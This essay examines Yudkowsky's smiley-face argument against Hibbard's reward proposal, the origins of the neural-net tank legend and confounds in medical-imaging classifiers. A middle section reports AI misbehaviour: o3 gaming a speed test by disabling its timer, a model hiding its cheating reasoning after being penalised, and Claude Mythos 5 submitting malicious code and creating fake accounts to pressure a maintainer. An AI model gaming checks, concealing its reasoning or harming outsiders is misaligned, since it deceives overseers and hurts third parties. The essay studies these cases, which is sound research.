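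Hibbard wanted machines to learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the penalty. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize both in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then "hard-wire" what these machines had learned into more complex ones, as the permanent source of their rewards. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so that they could work towards it. Hibbard called the resulting motive love.

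Yudkowsky's quotation from the column stops just before two relevant passages. In the first, Hibbard suggests also rewarding machines for people's health and wealth. In the second, he warns against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because this might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people rate their happiness at 8 and a tenth rates hers at 2, the tenth person's death raises the average from 7.4 to 8. Hibbard therefore knew that a well-meant reward could go badly wrong, but Yudkowsky's objection is about an earlier step, in which the simple machines learn what happiness looks like.

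### Smiley faces

Suppose engineers train a network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Yudkowsky asks whether it would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. He then asks whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if a network that did so supplied the rewards of a superintelligence.

The pictures are tiny because small ones take little material to make. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a molecular smiley face needed ten thousand atoms, one person's body would contain enough material for 7 × 10²³ of them. A system that searches hard for reward will tend to find whatever its recognizer accepts that takes the fewest resources to produce, even if the recognizer makes very few mistakes.

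This makes the problem worse than the one in the tank story. A network that misclassifies one picture in a million is excellent at sorting other people's photographs, but it is much less safe as the goal of a machine that makes its own pictures and gains by finding one the network gets wrong.

The tank network failed because someone moved it from the researchers' photographs to the Pentagon's, whereas a growing AI would change its own situation. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things people like, so the programmers see happy people and conclude that their design works. Once it has its own advanced technology, it can produce smiles, or things its recognizer counts as smiles, by other means. The programmers never corrected it about molecular smiley faces because the case never came up. By the time it does, the AI is smarter than they are and has a reason to resist correction.

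### "The code is the AI"

Yudkowsky responds to most people's first reaction, which is that a superintelligence would surely know that nobody meant this. He says that programmers do not give the AI its code to look over and hand back if it contains a mistake. "The code is the AI," he writes, and there is no separate mind with a better idea of what the program is for. An AI whose code rewards smiley faces may realize that its programmers would be horrified, but this knowledge does not change what the code rewards.

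People are hoping for what programmers jokingly call the Do-What-I-Mean (DWIM) instruction. Yudkowsky thinks it might be possible to write code that takes into account whether its programmers wrote the wrong code. But somebody would have to write it, because ordinary computer chips don't automatically correct code to match what the programmer intended.

The people who write such code can also make mistakes. Eric Raymond's dictionary of programmers' slang, which Yudkowsky cites for the term, gives an example. Warren Teitelman had written a real, limited DWIM feature that corrected typing errors, and he added it to the command system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A colleague there typed a command to delete his backup files. He had none, so the feature interpreted the command as one to delete everything and started doing so. The colleague stopped it after losing about half a dozen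 files.

In Yudkowsky's own example, a superintelligence with a DWIM instruction to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewrite their brains to make them as satisfied as possible. He says this outcome is not inevitable and offers the example only to show that DWIM is a hard technical problem that Hibbard's proposal does not mention.

### Five emails in June 2006

Hibbard read the draft the day after Yudkowsky announced it, and the two argued about it by email, copying in several mailing lists. Hibbard (2006) opened on 5 June with three complaints. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He also said he had replaced the 2001 plan in a 2004 paper. In the new version,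 one set of processes would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. A second set would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness the first set recognized.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that the problem arises in supervised learning generally and that Hibbard had not described any method that avoided it. An army network the size of a galaxy would have given exactly the same result, he argued, and that result looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers wanted. He said he had made the same mistake for some years, measuring stupidity by distance from his own goals. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 plans, but offered to add a footnote with a link to Hibbard's reply.

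On 7 June Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was claiming that reinforcement learning could never produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. He said the tank network was simply a failure of intelligence, and called the smiley-face machine an unfair example because it was brilliant at everything except recognizing people. He now rejected a hard-wired recognizer and listed six features that a fairer example should have. For instance, the machine would recognize people and their emotions as well as any human, and it would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing miserable people.

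Yudkowsky made his best argument in a long reply on 12 June, and Hibbard made his in a response three days later. Hibbard also put a short public statement online, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). In it he accuses Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason, because the scenario needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

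In the 12 June email, Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. Almost any program could, because two photographs are two strings of ones and zeros, and a computer can check whether they are the same. He is asking how the AI will *sort* them. Nothing in a photograph shows which pile it belongs in, because the right pile depends on what the person sorting wants. Thinking that the photograph itself determines the pile is the mind projection fallacy again.

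Yudkowsky makes the point by reversing the tank story. In his version, the researchers want a weather detector and use the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning method. They are dismayed to find that the network has learned to detect tanks, and they call it stupid too.

Then he gives an example with two sets of data. The AI trains on the first set, which consists of three smiles labelled "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars labelled "minus". It becomes superintelligent and meets a second set of eighteen things, some of them new. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

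| Thing | Label in training | Rule the programmers wanted | Another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Plus | Plus | Plus |
| Dogs, cats, boats, cars | Minus | Minus | Minus |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | Never shown | Minus | Minus |
| Molecular smiley faces | Never shown | Minus | Plus |

More intelligence does not help the AI choose, because the second set contains no information about which rule the programmers meant. That information has to come from the first set and from how the AI learns from it.

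Yudkowsky (2008) adds arithmetic in *Magical Categories*, a blog post written after the chapter. In a simpler case than the post's, an image of three pixels, each black or white, can take 8 forms, and there are 2⁸ or 256 ways to sort those forms into two piles. Once a teacher has labelled four of the forms, 16 ways of sorting remain, of which 8 put any given unlabelled form in one pile and 8 put it in the other. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, which can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, so a teacher could label only a tiny fraction of them. A learner can go beyond its examples only because it favours some rules over others from the start. This preference, called its inductive bias, may not match that of the person who chose the labels.

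Hibbard replied on 15 June that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a method of solving it. He counted evolution as an example, because survival rewards some mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reward some theories. He believed that human brains also learn by reinforcement, and that humans agree about categories well enough to understand each other. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would therefore learn the same ones, and nearly everyone agrees that a tiny molecular smiley face is not a human being.

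### What each side got right

Yudkowsky wins the argument about contradictory assumptions. In Hibbard's 2001 plan, simple machines learn to recognize happiness before anyone builds the intelligent ones, and engineers then fix the result in place. An AI of that design could, without contradiction, know everything about faces while its rewards still came from the crude old recognizer. Hibbard's promise of a recognizer more accurate than any human does not solve the problem, because engineers can measure accuracy only on cases they have thought to test.

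Hibbard is right that reinforcement learning covers far more than the army's network, and that one network's failures do not prove anything about all possible methods. Yudkowsky overstates his case when he says that a galaxy-sized network would have given *exactly* the same result, since size alone guarantees neither success nor failure. By his own account of the weather detector, a slightly different learning method might have picked out the tanks.

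The smiley face case is also easy to fix. As Hibbard says, engineers can train even a simple network to tell drawn faces from real ones by adding some drawn faces to the "minus" pile. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers with harder cases. A very realistic miniature sculpture of a face might still pass as real. Most people would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is paint, so even people's own category of smiles changes with the task. New technology also produces cases that no old example could settle. An AI could not learn from photographs of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder, because none of them was on life support.

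He adds that the plan would fail even with a perfect smile recognizer, because a superintelligence could wire real human faces into a permanent smile and copy them. In the chapter's terms, this would be a philosophical failure rather than a technical one.

Hibbard's six conditions do not address the point in dispute. The first simply requires a machine to recognize people and their emotions correctly, and the other five concern what it should do with human happiness once it has done so. Yudkowsky's dismissal of the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" was rude but mostly right.

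It was unfair, though, to say that the 2004 plan did not differ in any important way. A recognizer that keeps learning can be corrected on cases nobody foresaw, as long as people can still correct it. Hibbard's claim was also modest. He did not think anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the strongest claim possible. He also said he would step in if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

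The 2004 plan has its own weakness because the machine learns from the agreement of the humans it *currently recognizes*. If it started to count something else as human, that thing's agreement would confirm the error. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection, in which he imagines an AI that mass-produces whatever its recognizer takes for programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

Something much like the 2004 plan later became common practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions supply the reward. In an early test in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made it look to the human judges as if it were grasping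 the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Despite such faults, the method works well enough that companies have used it to make language models much more helpful.

Hibbard's forecast that capable machines would learn human categories has held up well. Any leading language model can explain why a galaxy full of smiley faces would be a disaster. But his reasoning was weaker than his conclusion. Humans agree about categories partly because they have nearly the same brains, which an AI would not share, so he was making the kind of inference from people to machines that Yudkowsky warns against. Language models instead came to share our categories by learning from enormous amounts of human writing.

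In 2008 Yudkowsky underestimated how much a system can learn from simple training on examples. In *Magical Categories* he describes the real problem of Friendly AI as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no set of examples can fully specify. He also mocks the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing moves. In 2024 researchers at DeepMind trained a network on ten million chess games, using scores from the program Stockfish as labels. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games without searching ahead.

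The remaining question is whether a system acts on the categories it has learned. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) retells the smiley-face story and focuses on this question. It argues that builders get what they programmed, which may not be what they wanted, and that cognitive power alone does not make the two match.

### Loosemore's checking code

The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side eight years later. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) calls the smiley-face machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and thinks Hibbard's reaction was quite reasonable. As a remedy, he proposes that the program include checking code to compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. If the AI worked out that it should cover the universe with smiley faces, the checking code would make it ask the programmers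 first, and they would say no.

In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky had thought such a check an extremely good idea but repeated his warning that an AI might satisfy it by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult people before it acts would rewire their brains without consulting them first. In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accuses Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency is the AI's top priority, when a designer could easily make it a low one.

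Yudkowsky and Loosemore describe different checks. Yudkowsky's AI maximizes its programmers' satisfaction, and one way to increase that is to change the programmers. Loosemore's AI must get permission before any action, so he is right that an AI following this rule would not alter anyone's brain without asking. But someone still has to define what counts as an action and what counts as asking, because an AI that chooses how to describe its own plan can get approval through its wording, without operating on anyone.

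More fundamentally, Loosemore argues that the smiley-face machine contradicts itself. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If everyone who built it protested that a plan was a mistake, it would have overwhelming evidence of an error, and it could ignore this evidence only if its designers had built in what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks this doctrine belongs to one style of AI, which reasons with explicit statements and a fixed goal. He expects better results from systems in which many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints, as in the human brain. He points out that nobody had built a system of the first kind with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion of the second kind already existed in the form of human beings.

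A reader commenting under Loosemore's essay explains where this goes wrong. Suppose that programmers try to specify benevolence but specify something else, which the reader calls B001. The AI may well discover that they wanted B002. Continuing to pursue B001 would not be an error in reasoning, because "maximize B001" is not a belief that evidence could refute. An AI can doubt all its conclusions and still have no reason to change its goal. Similarly, people understand why natural selection produced sexual desire, and they use contraceptives anyway.

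Loosemore's idea works better if the builders make the goal itself uncertain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have studied machines that pursue whatever a person wants while being uncertain what that is. Suppose such a machine assigns a plan a 95% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 5% chance of being worth −100. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If it asks first, and she stops the plan whenever it would hurt her, the expected value is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. The machine does better by asking, and it has no reason to tamper with her answer, which is its best evidence about its goal. This is close to a working DWIM. It fails if the machine becomes certain of a wrong account of what she wants, because it then gains nothing by asking. The builders also still have to specify how a person's words and actions count as evidence of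 what she wants.

### Knowing what people want and doing something else

Researchers can now test whether a machine that understands its makers' intention will follow it, which nobody could do in 2006. They can ask a model what its users want and then watch what it does.

Some of the clearest cases come from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In June 2025 the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had instead returned an answer the grading software had already computed and disabled the code that timed its work. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user intended, and it answered no each time. Earlier that year, researchers at OpenAI had found a model writing "Let's hack" in its private reasoning before it cheated on programming tests. When they penalized such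 thoughts in training, the model mostly kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

These models could sort honest solutions from dishonest ones much as a person would, so Hibbard was right about what they would learn. But their training had rewarded passing tests, and they had also learned to pass tests without doing the work. The tests were a proxy for what users wanted, as cloudy skies had been for tanks, but unlike the army's network, these models could recognize what users wanted.

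Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during the July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which involved real people. The institute's incident paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The attempt failed and did no harm.

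The institute then reran the situation in simulation to find out why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

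A model with a gap like this may still care about harm. The students who passed a quiz about Uncomp and then misremembered it as moving had the right belief and failed to use it. A model deep in a long task may likewise never consider the question that the researchers asked it separately. However, AISI found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against this as the whole explanation. In Anthropic's study of the earlier incidents, unambiguous evidence did stop the model, so the facts about harm seem to influence what such models do, but not reliably.

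The invalid reasons make the result harder to interpret. If a model writes that nobody real is involved, it may believe this, or training may have taught it to produce excuses for continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour calls for the same caution. According to AISI, newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested.

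The testers had themselves relied on a sort of DWIM. They had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and Cyber Daily quotes their explanation that it had not been clear such instructions were necessary "when using models with alignment training". They had also set up the tasks wrongly, and the lack of an apparent solution pushed the models towards stranger methods. A human security tester in the same position would probably have stopped and reported that the exercise was broken without being told to.

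None of these models did anything as extreme as covering a galaxy with smiley faces, and most of the harm they attempted served a task that a person had given them. A few months before the incident, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research when working as assistants in a laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Models that know what people want can evidently act on it, but their knowledge does not guarantee that they will, and a test reliably shows how they will behave only in situations like the ones it covers.

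## Where the tank story came from

Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that the tank story may be apocryphal. He writes that people often cite it as fact but that he could not find a first-hand report. He refers readers to a web page by Neil Fraser and a software tutorial by Philippe Crochat and Daniel Franklin, neither of which gives a source. He adds that failures of this type are a major concern for anyone building and testing neural networks.

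### The chapter's two sources

In Fraser's (1998) version, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon wants to give every tank a camera and a computer that warns the crew of threats. The rest of the plot matches the chapter's, with the same numbers, division into halves, perfect score, failure at the Pentagon and weather, which is cloudy in the photos with tanks and sunny in the photos without them.

Crochat and Franklin's 2000 tutorial can't have supplied these details, because it doesn't mention a forest, the number of photographs or a second test. It says only that the US Army showed its classifier pictures of Soviet tanks on a sunny day and American tanks on a cloudy day.

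Fraser thinks the story shows that nobody can understand a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons, but Yudkowsky uses it to show that more than one rule can fit the same data. That would be true even if we understood every weight in the network. Fraser also says the story might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter".

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought it did matter whether the story was true. He spent years looking for a first-hand source, partly because Yudkowsky had cited only second-hand ones. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he collects more than twenty versions and concludes that the story is not true as people usually tell it. One version comes from a 2003 computing textbook by Null and Lobur. They repeat Fraser's 200 photographs and, like him, end by calling the government the "proud owner" of an expensive weather detector, but they present the story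 as a real US military research project.

### Back to a television programme

The earliest full printed version Gwern found is in a 1992 article by the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. In their version, the Army photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, the reverse of Fraser's version, and the network learned to detect shadows.

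The brothers call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same passage in a book that year but left out the words "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The book revised one from 1972 that doesn't contain the story. A similar story appeared in an episode of the BBC series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on 8 November 1991, and Gwern thinks Dreyfus was probably the source of that too.

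The only evidence for the story before 1991 comes from people's later memories. One person recalled a lecturer telling it in 1990. Another, Chris Brew, said he heard it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network.

Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, told another version in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in January 2011. In his version, one set of pictures was slightly darker because someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather, and the perceptron was measuring the total light. He says this happened at "one of our research institutions" but does not name the institution, the researchers or the year.

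Just before that, Minsky tells a much better supported story, about a confound he found himself in a friend's work. The friend, in Italy, had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner of the page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron had been using this difference.

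### How the versions disagree

The table compares eight versions. Besides those already mentioned, it includes one from a lecture at Rice University and three that Gwern attributes to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, the AI author Blay Whitby and the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio.

| Version | What the photographs showed | What the network detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows: tanks in sunshine, empty woods under cloud |
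| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Sky: tanks under cloud, bare trees in sunshine |
| Crochat and Franklin, 2000 | Soviet and American tanks | Weather: Soviet tanks in sunshine, American tanks under cloud |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Picture quality: publicity shots and blurred spy photographs |
| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood copies | Clouds |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Film development |
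| Whitby, 2012 | A range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows: tanks in the morning, none after lunch |
| Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness: American tanks in sunshine, Russian tanks under cloud |

In Minsky's version, the researchers discover the mistake within hours. In another version, they discover it during a demonstration for military officials. In the Rice lecture, robot tanks start firing wildly on a hazy day.

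In some versions, the network makes a different mistake. It fails as soon as the researchers test it on photographs they had kept back, which is a sign that it only memorized its examples. The network in the chapter passes this test, but it has learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

People also garble true stories, so these disagreements don't prove that nothing happened. The missing source is stronger evidence. If the story were true, at least one citation should eventually lead to an obscure report or a named researcher, but the chains Gwern followed end at Dreyfus or at somebody's memory. Kaufman adds that the story lets its audience feel superior to experts, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. He also thought it odd that people were already calling the event a legend only five or ten years after it could have happened, but he withdrew this argument in 2017, when he learned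 that researchers had been working on the problem since the early 1960s.

The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, has an entry for the tank story called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The entry includes a copy of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), an essay that argues the incident never happened.

### A question in Los Angeles

On 26 February 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say he was the source of the story. He wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. At the end, Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

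Fredkin doesn't say that anyone checked. Gwern reasons that Fredkin, being well connected in a small field, would probably have heard if someone had proved him right, and would then have mentioned it. Fredkin could plausibly have been at such a talk, since he ran a Los Angeles company that worked on computer imaging, much of it for the military.

In Fredkin's account the sun shines on the tanks, as it does in the Dreyfus brothers' version. Their version may come from his remark, and someone may have reversed the weather later, before Fraser wrote. But Fredkin was writing after the story had been in print for twenty years, so he may have been remembering the detail from a published version.

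### Kanal and Randall's tank recognizer

A real project from those years fits part of the story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Kanal and Neal Randall published a paper on it in 1964. The first layer detected simple features in small overlapping patches of the image, and two further layers combined the results into a decision.

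The project's researchers had already thought about brightness. In a 1962 report on the preliminary studies, Kanal and others describe a processing step called the Laplacian, which they say "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A common version adds up the brightness of a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the point's own brightness. Suppose a point has brightness 50 and its neighbours have 50, 50, 50 and 90. The result is 240 − 200, or 40. If the whole picture is 30 units brighter, the result is 360 − 320, which is still 40. The operation keeps edges, where brightness changes from one point to the next, and discards the overall level.

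A system that receives only the Laplacian's output can't sort pictures by overall brightness, so Fredkin's suggestion would not apply to it. But the Laplacian keeps edges, including those of sharp shadows, so it would not by itself have ruled out the mistake in the Dreyfus brothers' version. Gwern adds that the photographs seem to have been taken from below any cloud and in similar lighting, which would prevent the mistake with shadows as well.

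In 1991 Kanal wrote that the project's method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so his team could not publish the results. The funding they had been promised then went to a group working on a different technology.

### From a question to an anecdote

Gwern suggests that Fredkin heard a talk about Kanal and Randall's system and asked whether it was only detecting brightness, and that nobody there could answer. People in the audience repeated the question as a good point about method, and later retellings presented the flaw as something that had really happened. Tellers invented missing details, such as how the researchers discovered the flaw. Eventually a version reached Hubert Dreyfus, whose article and book spread it worldwide.

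| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Kanal and Randall built a tank recognizer | Their 1964 paper and Kanal's recollection |
| Fredkin asked about brightness at a talk | His own email, about fifty years later |
| The talk was about Kanal and Randall's system | Gwern's inference |
| Listeners turned the question into a finding | Gwern's inference |
| Secrecy kept the researchers from correcting the rumour | Kanal confirms the secrecy, and Gwern infers its effect |
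| Dreyfus passed on a version that began with Fredkin | Dreyfus's publications show that he told the story, but not where he heard it |

The link between Fredkin and Kanal is the weakest part. Fredkin remembered a "random net" that someone had trained. Kanal says that his team estimated the weights by statistical methods instead of training the network step by step. Fredkin may have used the term loosely, or he may have heard about a different machine.

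Gwern thinks this is unlikely, because he would expect another Army project to have left declassified reports, and his search for early papers on neural networks and tanks mostly found papers about tanks for mixing chemicals. But the archives contain more candidates than this suggests. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) uses declassified files to show that the CIA's photographic interpretation centre studied Rosenblatt's perceptron from 1963 to 1966. Its analysts could not keep up with the film from spy planes and satellites, and their managers hoped a machine could make the first pass through it. In *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, Irwin (2024) also examines the agency's perceptron tests, alongside the work of its human photo interpreters.

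O'Connor quotes a 1966 contract document that lists several rival systems, including a Tactical Target Recognizer for the Army and Minos II, which a Stanford laboratory built for the Army's Fort Monmouth. The 1989 article *Programming Paradigms* jokingly translates the official aim of the MINOS project as building a machine to spot tanks in aerial photographs. It also mentions evidence that Minsky visited the laboratory and knew about its results. MINOS could therefore be the source of his tank story, but he may equally have been repeating what everyone else had heard.

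At least one contractor did train a program to tell tanks from background, among other tasks. The CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes the program, which adjusted its weights after each mistake until it had learned all its examples. The engineers mainly wanted to know whether it still worked when they moved or rotated the image. They had few pictures of each kind of target and wanted several hundred, so the tank and background pictures could quite possibly have differed in lighting by accident.

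These finds make it less certain that the talk Fredkin heard was about Kanal and Randall's work. But none of them involves a network that sorted its photographs by the weather, so they don't confirm the story.

### What the doubt costs the argument

For Yudkowsky's main purpose, an invented example would have done as well, and in his emails to Hibbard he used one.

But Yudkowsky's footnote calls such failures a major practical concern. That is a claim about how often they happen, and a legend can't support it, no matter how many people repeat the story.

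Some people who know that the story is doubtful still think something very like it probably happened, because the mistake is easy to make and Minsky saw a similar one. Somebody probably did make this mistake, though not necessarily the Army. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, for instance, made it while building a classifier for 54 kinds of insect. His student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single kind. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of which parts of each image it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich knew the tank story and was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book".

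In a real case involving tanks, the Soviet army trained dogs in the Second World War to attack German tanks but used its own tanks for practice. According to Gwern, the dogs then went for Soviet tanks because they had learned to recognize the smell of the fuel or the fuel canisters.

Real cases can also turn into legends. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. They wanted to test whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of the classifier's decisions, and nearly all did. A year later, another writer described the classifier as having simply learned the wrong thing.

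### Hospitals, X-rays and refried beans

Medical imaging has some of the best-measured examples. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did. A network could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an image came from, and a network trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time.

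Researchers often score such systems by the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. Ranking the patients by hospital alone scored about 0.86. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the healthy cases came from the NIH. So in about 73% of pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, and the ranking is right. In about 25% of pairs, both patients are from the same place, and half of those pairs count as right, which brings the total to roughly 0.86.

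The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana University. The Indiana images might just have been harder, so Zech's team also varied the confound. When they made pneumonia equally common in the training images from both hospitals, performance held up in Indiana. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than a failed demonstration at the Pentagon would have been, because the researchers created the confound themselves and measured its effect.

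In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in systems for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers had often taken images of sick patients from one collection and images of healthy patients from another, much as the Army in the story photographed tanks on one day and trees on another. Networks trained this way were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same collections but scored only about 0.7 to 0.8 on images from elsewhere. They were relying partly on text markers near the edges of the X-rays.

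In December 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed how easily this happens. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The networks scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although a knee presumably contains no record of either. The networks were using other information in the images that correlated with diet, and preprocessing the images did not eliminate the problem.

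### Whether the problem is exaggerated

Gwern accepts that data can mislead a network in this way but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. He argues that a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness. Developers usually standardize the brightness of images, and they train on copies randomly lightened, darkened, cropped and flipped. They also tend to start with a network already trained to recognize many kinds of object in a million or more varied photographs. And they can map which parts of an image affect the network's output, using maps like the one that exposed Dietterich's bubbles.

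He also points out that real failures are usually partial. In a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, a classifier that recognized cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% when they tried it on another. Despite the drop, the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. The X-ray results fit this pattern, since even the COVID-19 networks did better than chance at other hospitals. The weather matched the label in every photograph in the tank story, but the match is usually looser in real data. A network that relies on the confound alone then gets some training examples wrong, and training to reduce those errors can lead it to learn something else as well.

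The medical cases count against some of his reassurance, though. Standardizing brightness doesn't remove a text marker, and networks for reading X-rays usually do start with training on ordinary photographs. Varied training images don't fully solve the problem either. In work presented in 2025, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He trained a network to identify which of three large, varied image collections a new picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. So even collections designed to be broad have recognizable patterns, which a network can exploit if they happen to correlate with the right answer.

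A partial failure may also be harder to notice than the one in the story. The Pentagon returned that classifier because it did no better than chance, but a classifier that scores 0.82 when its makers expected 0.93 may stay in use.

It isn't always clear whether a feature is a confound. Doctors often put a ruler beside a skin growth that worries them, and a network for detecting skin cancer learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Gwern notes that this might be harmless in practice, because doctors will keep measuring the growths that worry them. It would matter if patients began photographing their own skin at home, because a ruler in those photos wouldn't indicate that a doctor was worried.

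Gwern would rather people stopped telling the tank story and worried more about systems whose builders have given them the wrong goal. He argues that a system with poor data does its intended task badly, whereas one with a wrong reward gets better at the wrong task as it becomes more capable. He gives a long list of examples to replace the legend, though not all of them are much better documented. Alex Irpan, who supplied three, says that his are second-hand and that he has seen no videos of the behaviour.

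Gwern's distinction is useful, but it doesn't hold in the case Yudkowsky used the story to illustrate. In Hibbard's 2001 plan, the trained recognizer supplies the reward, so a confound in its training data becomes a flaw in the machine's goal. Gwern expects errors from biased data to be self-limiting, because each mistake gives the system a new example to learn from. That works only if somebody labels the new example correctly and the system can still be corrected.

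## How the chapter reworked earlier writing on Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had been publishing on Friendly AI for five years when he announced the chapter's draft in June 2006, and he had already used several of its examples. He had also given up most of his original proposals, so the chapter partly condenses the older work and partly replaces it.

### A design for a friendly mind

The longest of the earlier texts, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June 2001 and explained at nearly book length how programmers might build a benevolent AI. In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only ultimate goal, and the AI values other things only because it expects them to serve that goal. It would want to improve its own code, for example, because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

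Suppose that flattering the programmers usually earned the AI more computing time, and that more computing time usually helped people, but that time earned by flattery never helped them. The AI would then see no value in flattery. Yudkowsky thought that Friendliness would not have to overrule other goals, because a goal that didn't serve Friendliness would never look desirable to the AI.

In his earlier writing on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky spent about thirty pages on anthropomorphism, which he called "the curse of futurists". He already held that people's instincts about other minds work only for human minds. But he wrote mostly about what an AI would lack, and his main example was someone punching an AI in the nose.

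### Punching an AI in the nose

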